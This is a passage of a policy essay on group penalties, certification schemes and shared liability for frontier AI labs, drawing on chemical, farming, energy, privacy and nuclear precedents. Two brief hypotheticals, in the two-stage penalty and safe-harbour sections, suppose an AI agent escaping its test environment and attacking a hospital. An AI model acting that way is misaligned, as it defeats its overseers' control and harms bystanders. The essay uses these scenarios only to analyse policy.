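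Barnett and King measured this effect in the chemical industry. They found 92 serious accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, not counting Bhopal, and followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical businesses. After each accident, they compared how the other firms' shares performed over the next five days with the performance expected from movements in the wider stock market.

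Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and after the programme began it was negligible. The loss shrank because accidents at member firms did less damage to other firms' shares than before. Members' own shares were no better protected than those of non-members, so non-members benefited without joining.

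Many other changes between 1980 and 2000 could also have affected share prices. Barnett and King checked whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal and found no sign of it. They suggest the improvement came from better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, paid for advertising, and worked with local officials on emergency plans. But the study did not measure this activity directly, so the explanation remains a guess.

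Together with the pollution studies, this finding suggests that Responsible Care reduced the blame chemical companies received for competitors' accidents without reducing pollution. This is rather worrying because the fear of that blame gave companies a reason to care about each other's safety. An AI industry body could likewise remove one of the labs' reasons to improve if it reassured the public before it had made the labs safer.

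### Adding outside certification

Outsiders soon noticed that members did not always keep their promises. In 1992, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group called 192 plants in the programme with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Of those plants, 58% responded, and only 17% of the respondents, about 19 plants, answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

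In 1996, the association introduced reviews by other companies, but the reviewers did not audit members or look for regulatory violations. When the campaigners repeated their experiment two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

The association then accepted a reform that critics had wanted for years. From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King names impartial checks as a feature of successful programmes, along with the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups.

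The auditors appear to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

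One explanation is that the auditors certified management practices, and a plant can have excellent procedures and still pollute. Government rules had also caught up with Responsible Care by 2002, so certification may have required little beyond the law. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that plants had enough reasons of their own to follow the safety rules.

An AI auditor could make the same mistake by checking only that a lab has a testing procedure. It would be more useful to check how often the lab's safeguards stop dangerous requests, and whether managers have ever delayed a release because of a bad test result. A failed audit also needs a consequence. King and Lenox conclude that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm but have nothing to gain from hurting it.

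### A shared target for farms in the Everglades

Florida has used a group target backed by individual penalties since the 1990s. Farms south of Lake Okeechobee, most of which grow sugar cane, drain into the Everglades. Their water carries phosphorus, which feeds cattails that crowd out the native sawgrass. The state's Everglades Forever Act of 1994 requires the farming basin as a whole to send 25% less phosphorus downstream than it would have under the practices of 1978 to 1988.

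The South Florida Water Management District measures phosphorus where water leaves the basin and adjusts the target for rainfall, because more washes off the fields in wet years. The basin fails if it misses the target three years in a row or exceeds a higher limit in any single year. The three-year rule protects farmers from a penalty for one year of bad luck, and the higher limit keeps them from ignoring a very bad year.

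While the basin passes, the district does not hold farms to individual phosphorus limits. If the basin fails, the district checks the records of individual farms. Every farm must monitor its own drainage water, so the district can see which ones release the most phosphorus and order them to do more to reduce it. Farms with good results are unlikely to receive such orders.

Farmers also had a shared financial incentive. They paid a tax that started at $24.89 an acre and was scheduled to rise in stages to $35. If the basin cut its phosphorus by more than 25%, all of them earned credits that could keep the tax at the original rate. For a 1,000-acre farm, the difference between the two rates was about $10,000 a year.

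The basin easily met its target. Over the first two decades, the average reduction was more than 50%, and in the year to April 2015 it was 79%. This is weak evidence that the group target worked, because every farm also needed a permit that required it to adopt approved practices, such as using less fertiliser and holding water on the fields for longer. Those individual duties might have produced most of the reduction without a shared target. And because the basin kept meeting its target, the district never tested whether it could move smoothly from a group failure to penalties for particular farms.

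An AI body could copy both the permit and the group target. The permit would require each lab to follow a short list of basic practices every year, and the target would cover results that are hard to trace to one lab.

### Energy targets for British industry

Britain used a similar two-stage test for factories, with a tax discount as the reward. In April 2001, the government introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use. Energy-intensive industries could sign Climate Change Agreements, under which their members paid only 20% of the tax if they met targets for saving energy or cutting emissions. At the original rate of 0.43p per kilowatt-hour, a factory using 10 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year would have paid £43,000 without an agreement and £8,600 with one.

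Each industry's trade association negotiated a target for the sector, and each site or company had its own target within it. The government checked the results every two years. If the sector met its target, every participant kept the discount, including those that had missed their own targets. If the sector fell short, participants that had met their own targets kept the discount, and the others lost it for the next two years unless they bought enough emissions allowances to cover the gap.

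This was fair to firms that did well, since they could not lose the discount because of another firm. But a factory that expected the rest of its sector to do well could miss its own target and still pay the lower tax.

When the government started a new version of the scheme in 2013, it removed that protection. A participant that missed its own target now had to pay a fee to keep the discount, whatever the rest of its sector had done. The fee started at £12 for each tonne of carbon dioxide above the target. The discount on electricity also rose to 90%, which made membership worth more.

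In *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (2014), Ralf Martin, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner compared factories inside the original agreements with those paying the full tax. Because firms chose whether to sign, a simple comparison would have been misleading, so the study used the eligibility rules, which depended largely on whether a plant's activities already fell under certain pollution regulations. It found that, compared with being in an agreement, paying the full tax reduced a plant's energy intensity (roughly, its energy use relative to its output) by about 18% and its electricity use by about 23%. It found no significant effect on jobs or plant closures.

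So the targets did less to save energy than the tax firms avoided by accepting them. The shelter for laggards may have contributed, but weak targets probably mattered more. Trade associations knew more than officials about how much energy their members could easily save, and many sectors beat their early targets by a wide margin. If AI labs negotiate their own group target, they will have the same advantage over the government and the same reason to ask for a target they expect to meet anyway.

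### Pausing together

For AI, the most developed proposal for a group response to one lab's failure is a shared pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), written by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A lab whose model failed would pause certain research and development, and the other labs would hear about the failure and pause related work. The labs would then study the danger and add safeguards, and would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

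Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what would make a lab stop:

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public expects it to | The lab can dispute the test or put up with the criticism |
| Agreement | It has promised the other labs | Labs outside the agreement keep working |
| Shared auditor | It has agreed to pause if any model the auditor tests fails | One auditor's error affects every lab |
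| Legal duty | The law requires it | Lawmakers are slow, and foreign labs may be out of reach |

A shared pause has an advantage over a shared fine because a lab that reports something dangerous in its own model loses much less if its rivals have to stop too. But a lab that had fallen behind might welcome a pause that held back the leader, and could exaggerate an alarming result to get one. Someone other than the labs should therefore decide whether a result is serious enough to justify a pause.

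A rule that stops the whole industry after a failed test needs a clearer result than Anthropic got from its biology tests. Labs will soon ignore a test so sensitive that it raises false alarms, while one that is too lenient will let them all continue towards the same danger.

It is also hard to define "related" work. Suppose one lab discovers that its model can design a new virus. Other labs might reasonably stop training models on biological data, but they could argue for weeks about whether a model that writes software counts as related. They would need enough detail to look for the same ability in their own systems, and that detail could help someone misuse the ability. A notice could name only the kind of ability and the test that revealed it, while an outside evaluator held the remaining details.

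Alaga and Schuett see competition law as a major obstacle because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products. The labs have so far done little to adopt the idea. The closest provision in Anthropic's current policy is its conditional duty to match its competitors' safety. Hassabis's proposed standards body could coordinate a slowdown, but he has not published a rule that would trigger one. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 did not require anyone else to wait.

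### Punishing firms that did nothing wrong

A lab that has followed every rule will object to being penalized for a rival's mistake. Its objection is stronger than that of flatmates on a joint lease, who choose each other, because a lab cannot choose its competitors or make them behave.

In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the law professor Daryl Levinson argues that punishing a group can be justified even when some members are not to blame. Members are often better placed than a government to find out who is misbehaving and stop them, and the threat of a shared penalty gives them a reason to do so. Company fines already work in roughly this way. They cost shareholders money, although most shareholders did nothing wrong, and give them a reason to appoint managers who will keep the staff in line.

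This is a good argument where members have real influence, as shareholders do over a board. It therefore supports group penalties for AI labs only to the extent that the scheme gives the labs such influence, for example through a right to see each other's incident reports or to demand an inspection. If a lab warned the industry body about a rival and the body ignored the warning, fining the lab that gave the warning would serve little purpose.

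The kind of penalty also matters. Losing a tax discount after a missed target is easier to defend than a fine, because the firm accepted the condition when it took the discount. A week's pause to look for a shared fault also differs from a punishment, just as airlines may ground every aircraft of one type after a crash without accusing all the pilots. The pause becomes harder to justify when a careful lab has checked its systems and is still not allowed to restart.

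### How a two-stage penalty would treat five labs

Florida and the original British scheme both suggest a compromise: use the group result to decide whether to look more closely, and individual results to decide who pays a penalty. Suppose the five labs in the earlier examples are allowed ten serious incidents a year between them, or two each. Labs A and B have one incident each, C and D have two each, and E, which has shortened its safety testing, has seven. The total is 13, so the industry has missed its target.

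All five labs would then have to open their records to outside investigators and share the cost of the work. The investigators would find that labs A, B, C and D had stayed within their limits and done the required tests, so those four would pay no fine. Lab E would be fined and would have to suspend the models involved until it completed the tests it had skipped. If lab D turned out to have hidden an incident, it would face a separate penalty.

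The fine can be smaller than a group fine. In the earlier example, extra care costs a lab $1 million and cuts the chance of missing the target by 5 percentage points, and the industry still misses in 10% of years when everyone is careful. If only lab E is careless, the chance of a miss is 15%. Suppose the investigators can identify a careless lab half the time. A fine of F dollars deters lab E if

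0.15 × 0.5 × F > $1 million,

which means that F has to be more than about $13.3 million. The fixed group penalty had to be at least $20 million for each lab, including the careful ones.

Investigators can also blame the wrong lab. If the fine is $16 million and they wrongly blame a careful lab after one miss in ten, that lab would expect to lose $160,000 a year through such errors, while a careless one would expect to pay $1.2 million. Taking care would still be slightly cheaper after adding its $1 million cost. Under the full group fine, the careful lab would expect to pay $4 million a year.

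The expected fine also rises as more labs cut corners. If all five did, the industry would miss its target in 35% of years, and each lab's expected fine would be $2.8 million. A lab would then be better off taking care even if it expected the other four not to.

These numbers depend on how often investigators can identify a careless lab. If they could do so less than a third of the time, the fine for an offender would have to exceed the $20 million that a group penalty requires. The two-stage scheme therefore suits failures that leave evidence, such as skipped tests or ignored warnings. If all five labs shortened their tests in a race without breaking a rule, the investigators would have nobody to fine, and a stricter minimum would work better.

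The British scheme's other weakness would remain: a lab could exceed its share without being investigated, as long as the industry met its target. If lab E had only four incidents, twice its share, and the rest had one each, the total would be eight. The industry would pass, and nobody would investigate lab E. This may be tolerable for minor incidents, because it saves the cost of inspecting every lab every year. But it would be reckless to overlook a lab that released a model that had failed a test for biological weapons. Such a breach should bring an immediate penalty for the lab responsible, whatever the group total.

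An urgent danger would also need a faster first stage. If an AI agent at lab E escaped from its test environment, all five labs could stop similar tests for a few days and check their own systems. If labs A, B and C found no fault, they would restart within a week. If D found the same weakness and reported it, D would stay paused until it had made the repair, but would pay no fine. Lab E would stay paused too, and investigators would ask whether it had ignored a warning. Labs A, B and C would lose a few days of testing, and D would have found its weakness before an agent used it to escape.

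## Exemptions for firms that take part, and how they are lost

A voluntary scheme cannot penalise a lab that never joins, so it has to offer firms something in return for the cost of audits and extra safeguards. Britain, for example, gave factories a tax discount. Most AI proposals offer a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a firm that meets stated conditions. A firm that breaks the conditions can lose this protection, so the offer also creates a penalty.

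### What a scheme can offer

| Offer | What the firm gains | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from some lawsuits | Certain victims cannot win damages from it | Compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit as a reason for care |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Courts start by assuming that it was careful | Some victims with thin evidence lose cases they might have won |
| Lighter inspection | Fewer visits and less paperwork | Some chances to catch a problem early |
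| Reduced fines | A smaller bill after a violation | Part of the deterrent |
| Relief from overlapping laws | One audit or report instead of several | Separate checks that might have found different faults |

An exemption that takes little away from the public may not persuade any firm to join. Suppose a lab expects to pay an average of $10 million a year in damages and legal costs because customers misuse its models, and that joining a scheme would cost it $4 million a year. Immunity from those lawsuits would save it $10 million, so it would join. A presumption of reasonable care that cut those costs by a quarter would save it only $2.5 million, so it would stay out. If it also expected $1 million a year in fines, a 50% discount on them would raise the total saving to $3 million, still less than the cost of joining.

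Immunity is also worth most to the firms that expect the most lawsuits. A careful lab that expected to lose $3 million a year in court would not pay $4 million for immunity, while a careless lab that expected to lose $20 million would be eager to join. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, may have had a similar problem, as its members polluted more than comparable firms outside it. A demanding certifier can prevent this, because a careless lab would have to spend far more than $4 million to pass.

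### Dean Ball's private regulators

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It would protect developers from tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongful acts that injure people or damage their property. The plan works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses private regulators that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
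2. Each private regulator publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants to take part chooses a regulator, which certifies it if it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
4. The certified developer gains protection from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The commission periodically audits the private regulators and decides whether to renew their licences.

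If a criminal used a certified lab's chatbot to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could not win damages from the lab, even if the lab had been somewhat careless. But if the lab's own AI agent escaped from a test and attacked the hospital, the hospital could still sue. Other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply to the lab.

A developer can lose the protection through its own conduct or its regulator's. The protection does not apply if the developer's behaviour legally counts as reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which means much worse than an ordinary lapse. The private regulator can also withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards. If the regulator itself has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses the protection.

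Ball added this group penalty because private regulators would compete for customers, and a developer might choose the most lenient. In his example, Companies A and B both use a regulator known for leniency. Company B's models cause a major harm after poor oversight, and the commission revokes the regulator's licence. Company A loses its protection too, and that risk gives it a reason not to choose that regulator.

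Ball wants several regulators because he expects competition to keep costs down and encourage new methods, such as AI agents that monitor compliance automatically. He also sees the opt-in scheme as a market test against ordinary tort law. But the test would mainly show which system developers prefer, because the people a misused model might hurt would have no say in the choice.

### Would developers avoid a lenient regulator?

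Suppose the lab from the earlier example, whose protection is worth $10 million a year, can choose between a lenient regulator that would cost it $2 million a year and a strict one that would cost $4 million. Each year the lenient regulator has a one-in-ten chance of losing its licence, which would leave the lab without protection for a year while it got certified elsewhere. The lab's expected loss is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million a year. That is less than the $2 million it saves, so it chooses the lenient regulator.

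If the lab could switch regulators within a month, the expected loss would be less than $100,000. If losing the licence also exposed the lab to lawsuits over the previous two years, about $30 million would be at stake, and the expected loss would rise to $3 million. The lab would then choose the strict regulator. Ball's framework does not specify how quickly a developer can switch or whether it loses protection for past harm, and whether the penalty works could depend on these details.

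Exposing developers to old claims would be harsh on those that had trusted their regulator's certificate in good faith. A fairer rule would expose only developers that knew, or should have known, that the regulator was ignoring violations.

The commission also has to notice that a regulator has been negligent. A disaster at Company B would not prove negligence by itself, because even a good regulator can miss something. The commission would need to know what the regulator had checked and what a competent one would have found. Establishing this could take years, and the lenient regulator would keep its customers in the meantime.

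Another objection is that a regulator with few members creates little peer pressure. If a dozen developers split evenly among four regulators, each developer would have only two peers, and the framework gives them no right to inspect one another. A regulator with a single member would create no peer pressure, but that member could not free-ride on anyone else's care and would bear the full consequences of choosing a bad regulator. The greater danger is that the regulator would depend on one customer for all its certification fees.

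The commission might hesitate to revoke a large regulator's licence. If the regulator certified ten of the twelve developers, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. The commission could instead bar the regulator from taking new customers, or give careful developers 90 days to pass another regulator's audit before their protection ended. The grace period would make the threat of revocation more believable, but would give developers less reason to choose their regulator carefully.

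Group decertification could protect a lenient regulator by discouraging developers from reporting it. If Company A found that the regulator was overlooking Company B's violations, Company A could lose its own protection by reporting this to the commission. The commission should therefore let a developer that reports such a problem keep its protection while it moves to another regulator.

### The children's privacy precedent

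The United States has used a similar arrangement to protect children's privacy for more than two decades. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) generally requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. An industry group can write its own guidelines and ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve them. The FTC invites public comments and has 180 days to decide.

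To win approval, the guidelines must protect children at least as well as the federal rule does. The group must also review each member at least once a year and have effective ways to discipline those that fall short. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the federal rule, so it can avoid fines of tens of thousands of dollars per violation. The FTC can still take a company to court if it has a certificate but ignores the guidelines.

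Some programmes did their job badly. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals and ran one of the approved programmes, told the public it checked its certified clients every year. In 2014, the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and its programme stayed approved. Three years later, it paid New York $100,000 after the state's attorney general accused it of failing to check children's websites properly for illegal tracking.

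The FTC approved the first programme in 2001 and removed none from its list until August 2021, when it removed Aristotle International. Aristotle had withdrawn after the FTC warned that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough. Until then, companies had never seen a weak programme removed, so they had little reason to choose one for its strictness.

In April 2025 the FTC published a rule that tightened the system. Programmes must now post a list of their members and certified websites or apps, and update it every six months. Their annual reports to the FTC must include more about complaints and discipline, and name the members that have left. The yearly reviews must cover data security as well as privacy, and every three years each programme must explain the technology it uses to check its members.

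These changes would be useful in an AI scheme too. A public list would let customers and journalists see which regulator each lab had chosen, and a record of departures would help the commission spot a lab that moved to a more lenient regulator after a bad audit. The COPPA record provides much less evidence on whether group decertification makes members more careful, because the FTC has removed only one programme.

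### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

California considered a similar bargain in 2025. In March, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his Senate Bill 813 with a plan for private AI certifiers. His office said that certified developers would be eligible for "certain legal protections".

The March text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), made those protections very broad. The state's attorney general would designate the certifiers. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence in court unless the defendant had committed intentional misconduct. This defence would have covered reckless and grossly negligent developers, whom Ball's framework excludes.

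The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation on five grounds, including that a certified system had caused significant harm, so even a careful certifier could lose its designation after one bad accident. But the bill did not specify what would happen to the certifier's other customers, so it lacked a clear version of Ball's group penalty.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) strongly criticised the defence. The committee gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the software's developer liable. The committee also warns that developers would do only enough to keep their certificates, and that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower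 their standards.

The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself, and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his framework, though he wrote that the views were his own. Fathom's interest is a good reason to have someone else write the conditions for designation, though it does not make the plan wrong.

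McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate in the May 2025 version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the wording in the Judiciary Committee's analysis, a victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption was a much smaller benefit, because a person suing for negligence normally has to prove a lack of care anyway.

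The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the bill then changed:

| Version | Who would choose the certifiers or verifiers | What a developer would get in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | A presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
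| June 2026 | The Business and Consumer Services Agency, under criteria that a new commission would write | No special protection |
| September 2026, as signed | The Government Operations Agency | No special protection, but a court can consider an audit as evidence |

Removing the protection did not satisfy the bill's opponents in the technology industry. TechNet, a trade group, had opposed the bill in 2025, partly because it thought the certifiers would exclude the industry's views. In January 2026, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), TechNet objected that the new version "lacks clear incentives". This criticism was fair, since the scheme was voluntary and no longer offered legal protection.

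Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations" and the procedures for suspending or removing them. These organisations are auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. They can charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

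Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the senator's office. Each designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first reports will not arrive before 2029.

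The liability shield has been removed. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use the audit to argue that it was careful, while a victim might use it to show that the developer ignored a warning. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so this clause probably changes little.

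Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

The law lets the state remove a bad auditor, but the auditor's clients would have no legal protection to lose, only whatever trust the audit had earned them. That trust may matter to business customers, who often want some assurance before they buy, but it is unlikely to persuade a lab to undergo an audit it expects to fail.

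Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to make audits mandatory, which removes the need to reward firms for taking part. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a federal discussion draft that would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year, and a bill passed by the Illinois legislature that requires annual audits. By July 2026, California had not required independent AI audits, although several bills that would do so were still before its legislature. The analysis suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of clear rules about who could carry out the audits and what standards they should use. SB 813 could therefore make a later mandate easier to enact.

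### Should an exemption cover a catastrophe?

Ball's full safe harbour could apply even if a terrorist used a certified model to make a biological weapon, as long as the developer had not been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The terrorist could not pay for the damage, so the victims might have nobody to sue who could compensate them.

Supporters of broad protection doubt that lawsuits do much to prevent such disasters. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an earlier post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that the possible losses are so extreme that managers tend not to think about them. If he is right, the public would give up little by removing the threat of a lawsuit, and would gain regular audits in return.

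Ball also thinks courts are badly suited to the job. Almost any harm that people cause with their intelligence is foreseeable in some way, so it is hard to decide which misuses a developer should have expected. Juries without expertise would help write the first safety standards, and one bad ruling could set back American AI development by months. He points out that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company for a criminal's use of its lines.

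The comparison with telephones is only partly convincing. As Ball acknowledges, many industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas his scheme would be voluntary for developers. Negligence law also makes a developer pay for misuse of its model only if the victim shows that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

Another weakness of Ball's framework is that it has no compensation fund, so a person injured through a certified developer's ordinary carelessness would get nothing from that developer. His own figures are a strong argument for replacing lawsuits with such a fund. He reports that only about half the money from tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

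A reader of Ball's newsletter raised the related objection that companies and their customers can agree on who bears a loss, but bystanders have no part in that agreement. This matters most for catastrophes, because nearly all the victims would be bystanders.

A complete exemption from liability would weaken deterrence most for disasters that are very large but that a lab could still afford to pay for. A pandemic that cost trillions of dollars would probably destroy the responsible lab whether or not anyone sued, so the threat of a lawsuit would add little. But one of the largest labs could survive paying for a cyberattack that caused $5 billion of damage. Liability for that amount would give it a strong reason to prevent the attack, and a complete exemption would remove that reason.

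Ball offers a compromise that deals with much of this problem. The law could limit full protection to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in property damage or fewer than a certain number of deaths. Above the limit, the developer would have either no protection or only a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Labs would still have a reason to join, because they would avoid lawsuits over smaller, more common misuses of their models.

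Ball notes that damage is difficult to estimate without a court case, so the law setting the limit would have to name a neutral assessor. It would also have to define "incident". If criminals used one model to steal $1,000 from each of a million people, the total loss would be $1 billion, but the developer could otherwise claim that each theft was a separate incident far below the limit.

A sudden cut-off would also mean that a small change in the damage estimate could greatly change what a developer owes. A careless developer would owe nothing for $490 million of damage but could owe $510 million if the estimate rose by $20 million. The law could instead make the developer liable only for damage above $500 million. The developer would then owe $10 million for $510 million of damage and $4.5 billion after the $5 billion cyberattack, which would preserve most of the deterrent where the developer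 could afford to pay.

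## Sharing the bill for a catastrophe

Liability for a $5 billion cyberattack makes a developer careful only if the developer has close to $5 billion to lose. Even a developer that could pay might not have to, because judges sometimes limit a company's liability for enormous harms when full liability seems unfair, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024).

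### When damages exceed a lab's assets

Suppose five labs each have $20 billion that a court could take, and a catastrophe at any one of them would cost $100 billion. A lab can spend $1 billion a year on extra care, which cuts its yearly risk of causing the catastrophe by 2 percentage points. This prevents an average of $2 billion of harm a year. But the lab can lose only $20 billion, so the extra care saves it an average of $0.4 billion a year, less than the $1 billion it costs, and the lab doesn't take it. If the catastrophe cost $200 billion, the same care would prevent $4 billion of harm a year but still save the lab only $0.4 billion.

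This example of the judgment-proof problem assumes strict liability, under which a lab pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a careful lab pays nothing. If the yearly risk is 3% without the extra care and 1% with it, a careless lab expects to pay $0.6 billion a year under either rule, while a careful lab expects to pay $0.2 billion under strict liability. Care therefore saves the lab $0.4 billion a year under strict liability and $0.6 billion under negligence. The $0.6 billion saving is still less than the cost of care, and it depends on a court being able to tell whether the lab was careful.

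Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence from polluting industries that firms with too little to lose take less care, but he doubts that this is the main problem in AI. He writes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, while many start-ups could not. His figures for the start-ups date from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for customers matters more to them.

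His test stops at $20 billion, though, because he is interested in what insurers can cover. A $100 billion catastrophe would have cost more than Anthropic was worth at that valuation, and its victims would have needed another source of money.

### Four ways to divide the bill

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect full damages from any firm legally responsible for the harm. That firm can then ask the other responsible firms for their shares. If one of them is bankrupt, the others bear the loss instead of the victim.

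Market-share liability instead deals with cases where the victim doesn't know whom to sue. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had sold DES, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved it could not have made the pills. In 1988 the same court decided that a company owed only its own share, so victims recover less if one of the makers has gone bankrupt.

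A similar rule might apply if investigators knew that an AI model had written a destructive computer virus but not whose model it was. Five labs with equal sales would each owe $20 billion for $100 billion of damage, which would compensate the victims in full. But each lab would pay only a fifth of the damage from its own model, so taking care would still save it just $0.4 billion a year. AI models also differ far more than pills made to the same formula, and a court might not accept sales as a measure of who probably caused the harm.

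The other two arrangements involve firms that had nothing to do with the accident. In compulsory mutual insurance, the law requires firms to buy cover from an insurer they own together. Under shared residual liability, firms pay the part of a rival's damages bill that the rival cannot pay.

| Arrangement | Who pays, and in what order | Whether fault matters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Any responsible firm pays everything, then recovers what it can from the other responsible firms | It depends on the law behind the claim, but uninvolved firms pay nothing |
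| Market-share liability | Every maker that cannot rule itself out pays its own share | The victim must show that the product was defective or its makers careless, but not whose product did the harm |
| Compulsory mutual insurance | Members pay premiums in advance, the insurer pays claims up to a limit, and the responsible firm pays the rest | Liability law decides whether a claim is valid; members pay premiums either way |
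| Shared residual liability | The responsible firm pays first, then its rivals | Liability law decides whether the first firm must pay; its rivals pay without fault |

### How nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

American nuclear power companies have worked under a shared bill for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee money for accident victims and to reassure investors who feared unlimited claims, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The law therefore limits what the industry has to pay as well as making it pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these sums as of July 2025:

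1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every site has to carry this cover, and the average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.
2. The owners of all the reactors in the scheme pay the next $15 billion or so. They divide the cost equally among 95 reactors, up to about $158 million for each.
3. If a court finds that claims may exceed this, the owners can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. That adds roughly $750 million.
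4. Congress then decides whether to provide further relief.

Reactor owners fund the second tier, and they pay only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the tier as industry self-insurance and calls the payments "retrospective premiums". After an accident that cost $5.25 billion, for example, private insurance would pay $500 million and the owners would pay the remaining $4.75 billion, or $50 million per reactor. People easily mistake the second tier for a government fund or an ordinary insurance policy. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies behind the first tier, adds to the confusion by also issuing a policy for the second.

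Victims might have to wait for the money. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that an owner then owed at most $10 million a year for each plant, out of a possible total of $95.8 million, so the full payment would have taken almost ten years.

The owners accept all liability for damages that courts award to the public and give up most of their legal defences (Congressional Research Service, 2018), so a family that had to leave home would not need to prove that anyone at the plant was careless.

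The largest American test was the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, which some did. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, around half of the $140 million then available from the first tier, so the owners of other reactors paid nothing.

Price-Anderson is good evidence that companies can tolerate a duty to pay for one another's accidents, but much weaker evidence that the duty makes them watch one another. The owner of a badly run reactor owes the same as the owner of a well-run one, and $158 million is small compared with the loss of the whole industry, the fear behind peer inspection by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The entire system also provides about $16 billion, less than a single lab could pay in the AI example.

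The value of a promise to pay later depends on how much the firm can pay. GAO reviewed the scheme's requirements because limited liability companies had begun to own reactors, and a parent company does not normally have to pay such a subsidiary's debts. An AI developer could likewise put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets, so a shared scheme would have to require the parent company to pay the subsidiary's share.

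### Friedman's plan to make rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), the law student Ben Gil Friedman proposes that a lab that causes a catastrophe should pay what it can, and all the other frontier developers should together cover the rest. His model is the state insurance guaranty association, through which insurers in a state pay the customers of an insurer that has failed.

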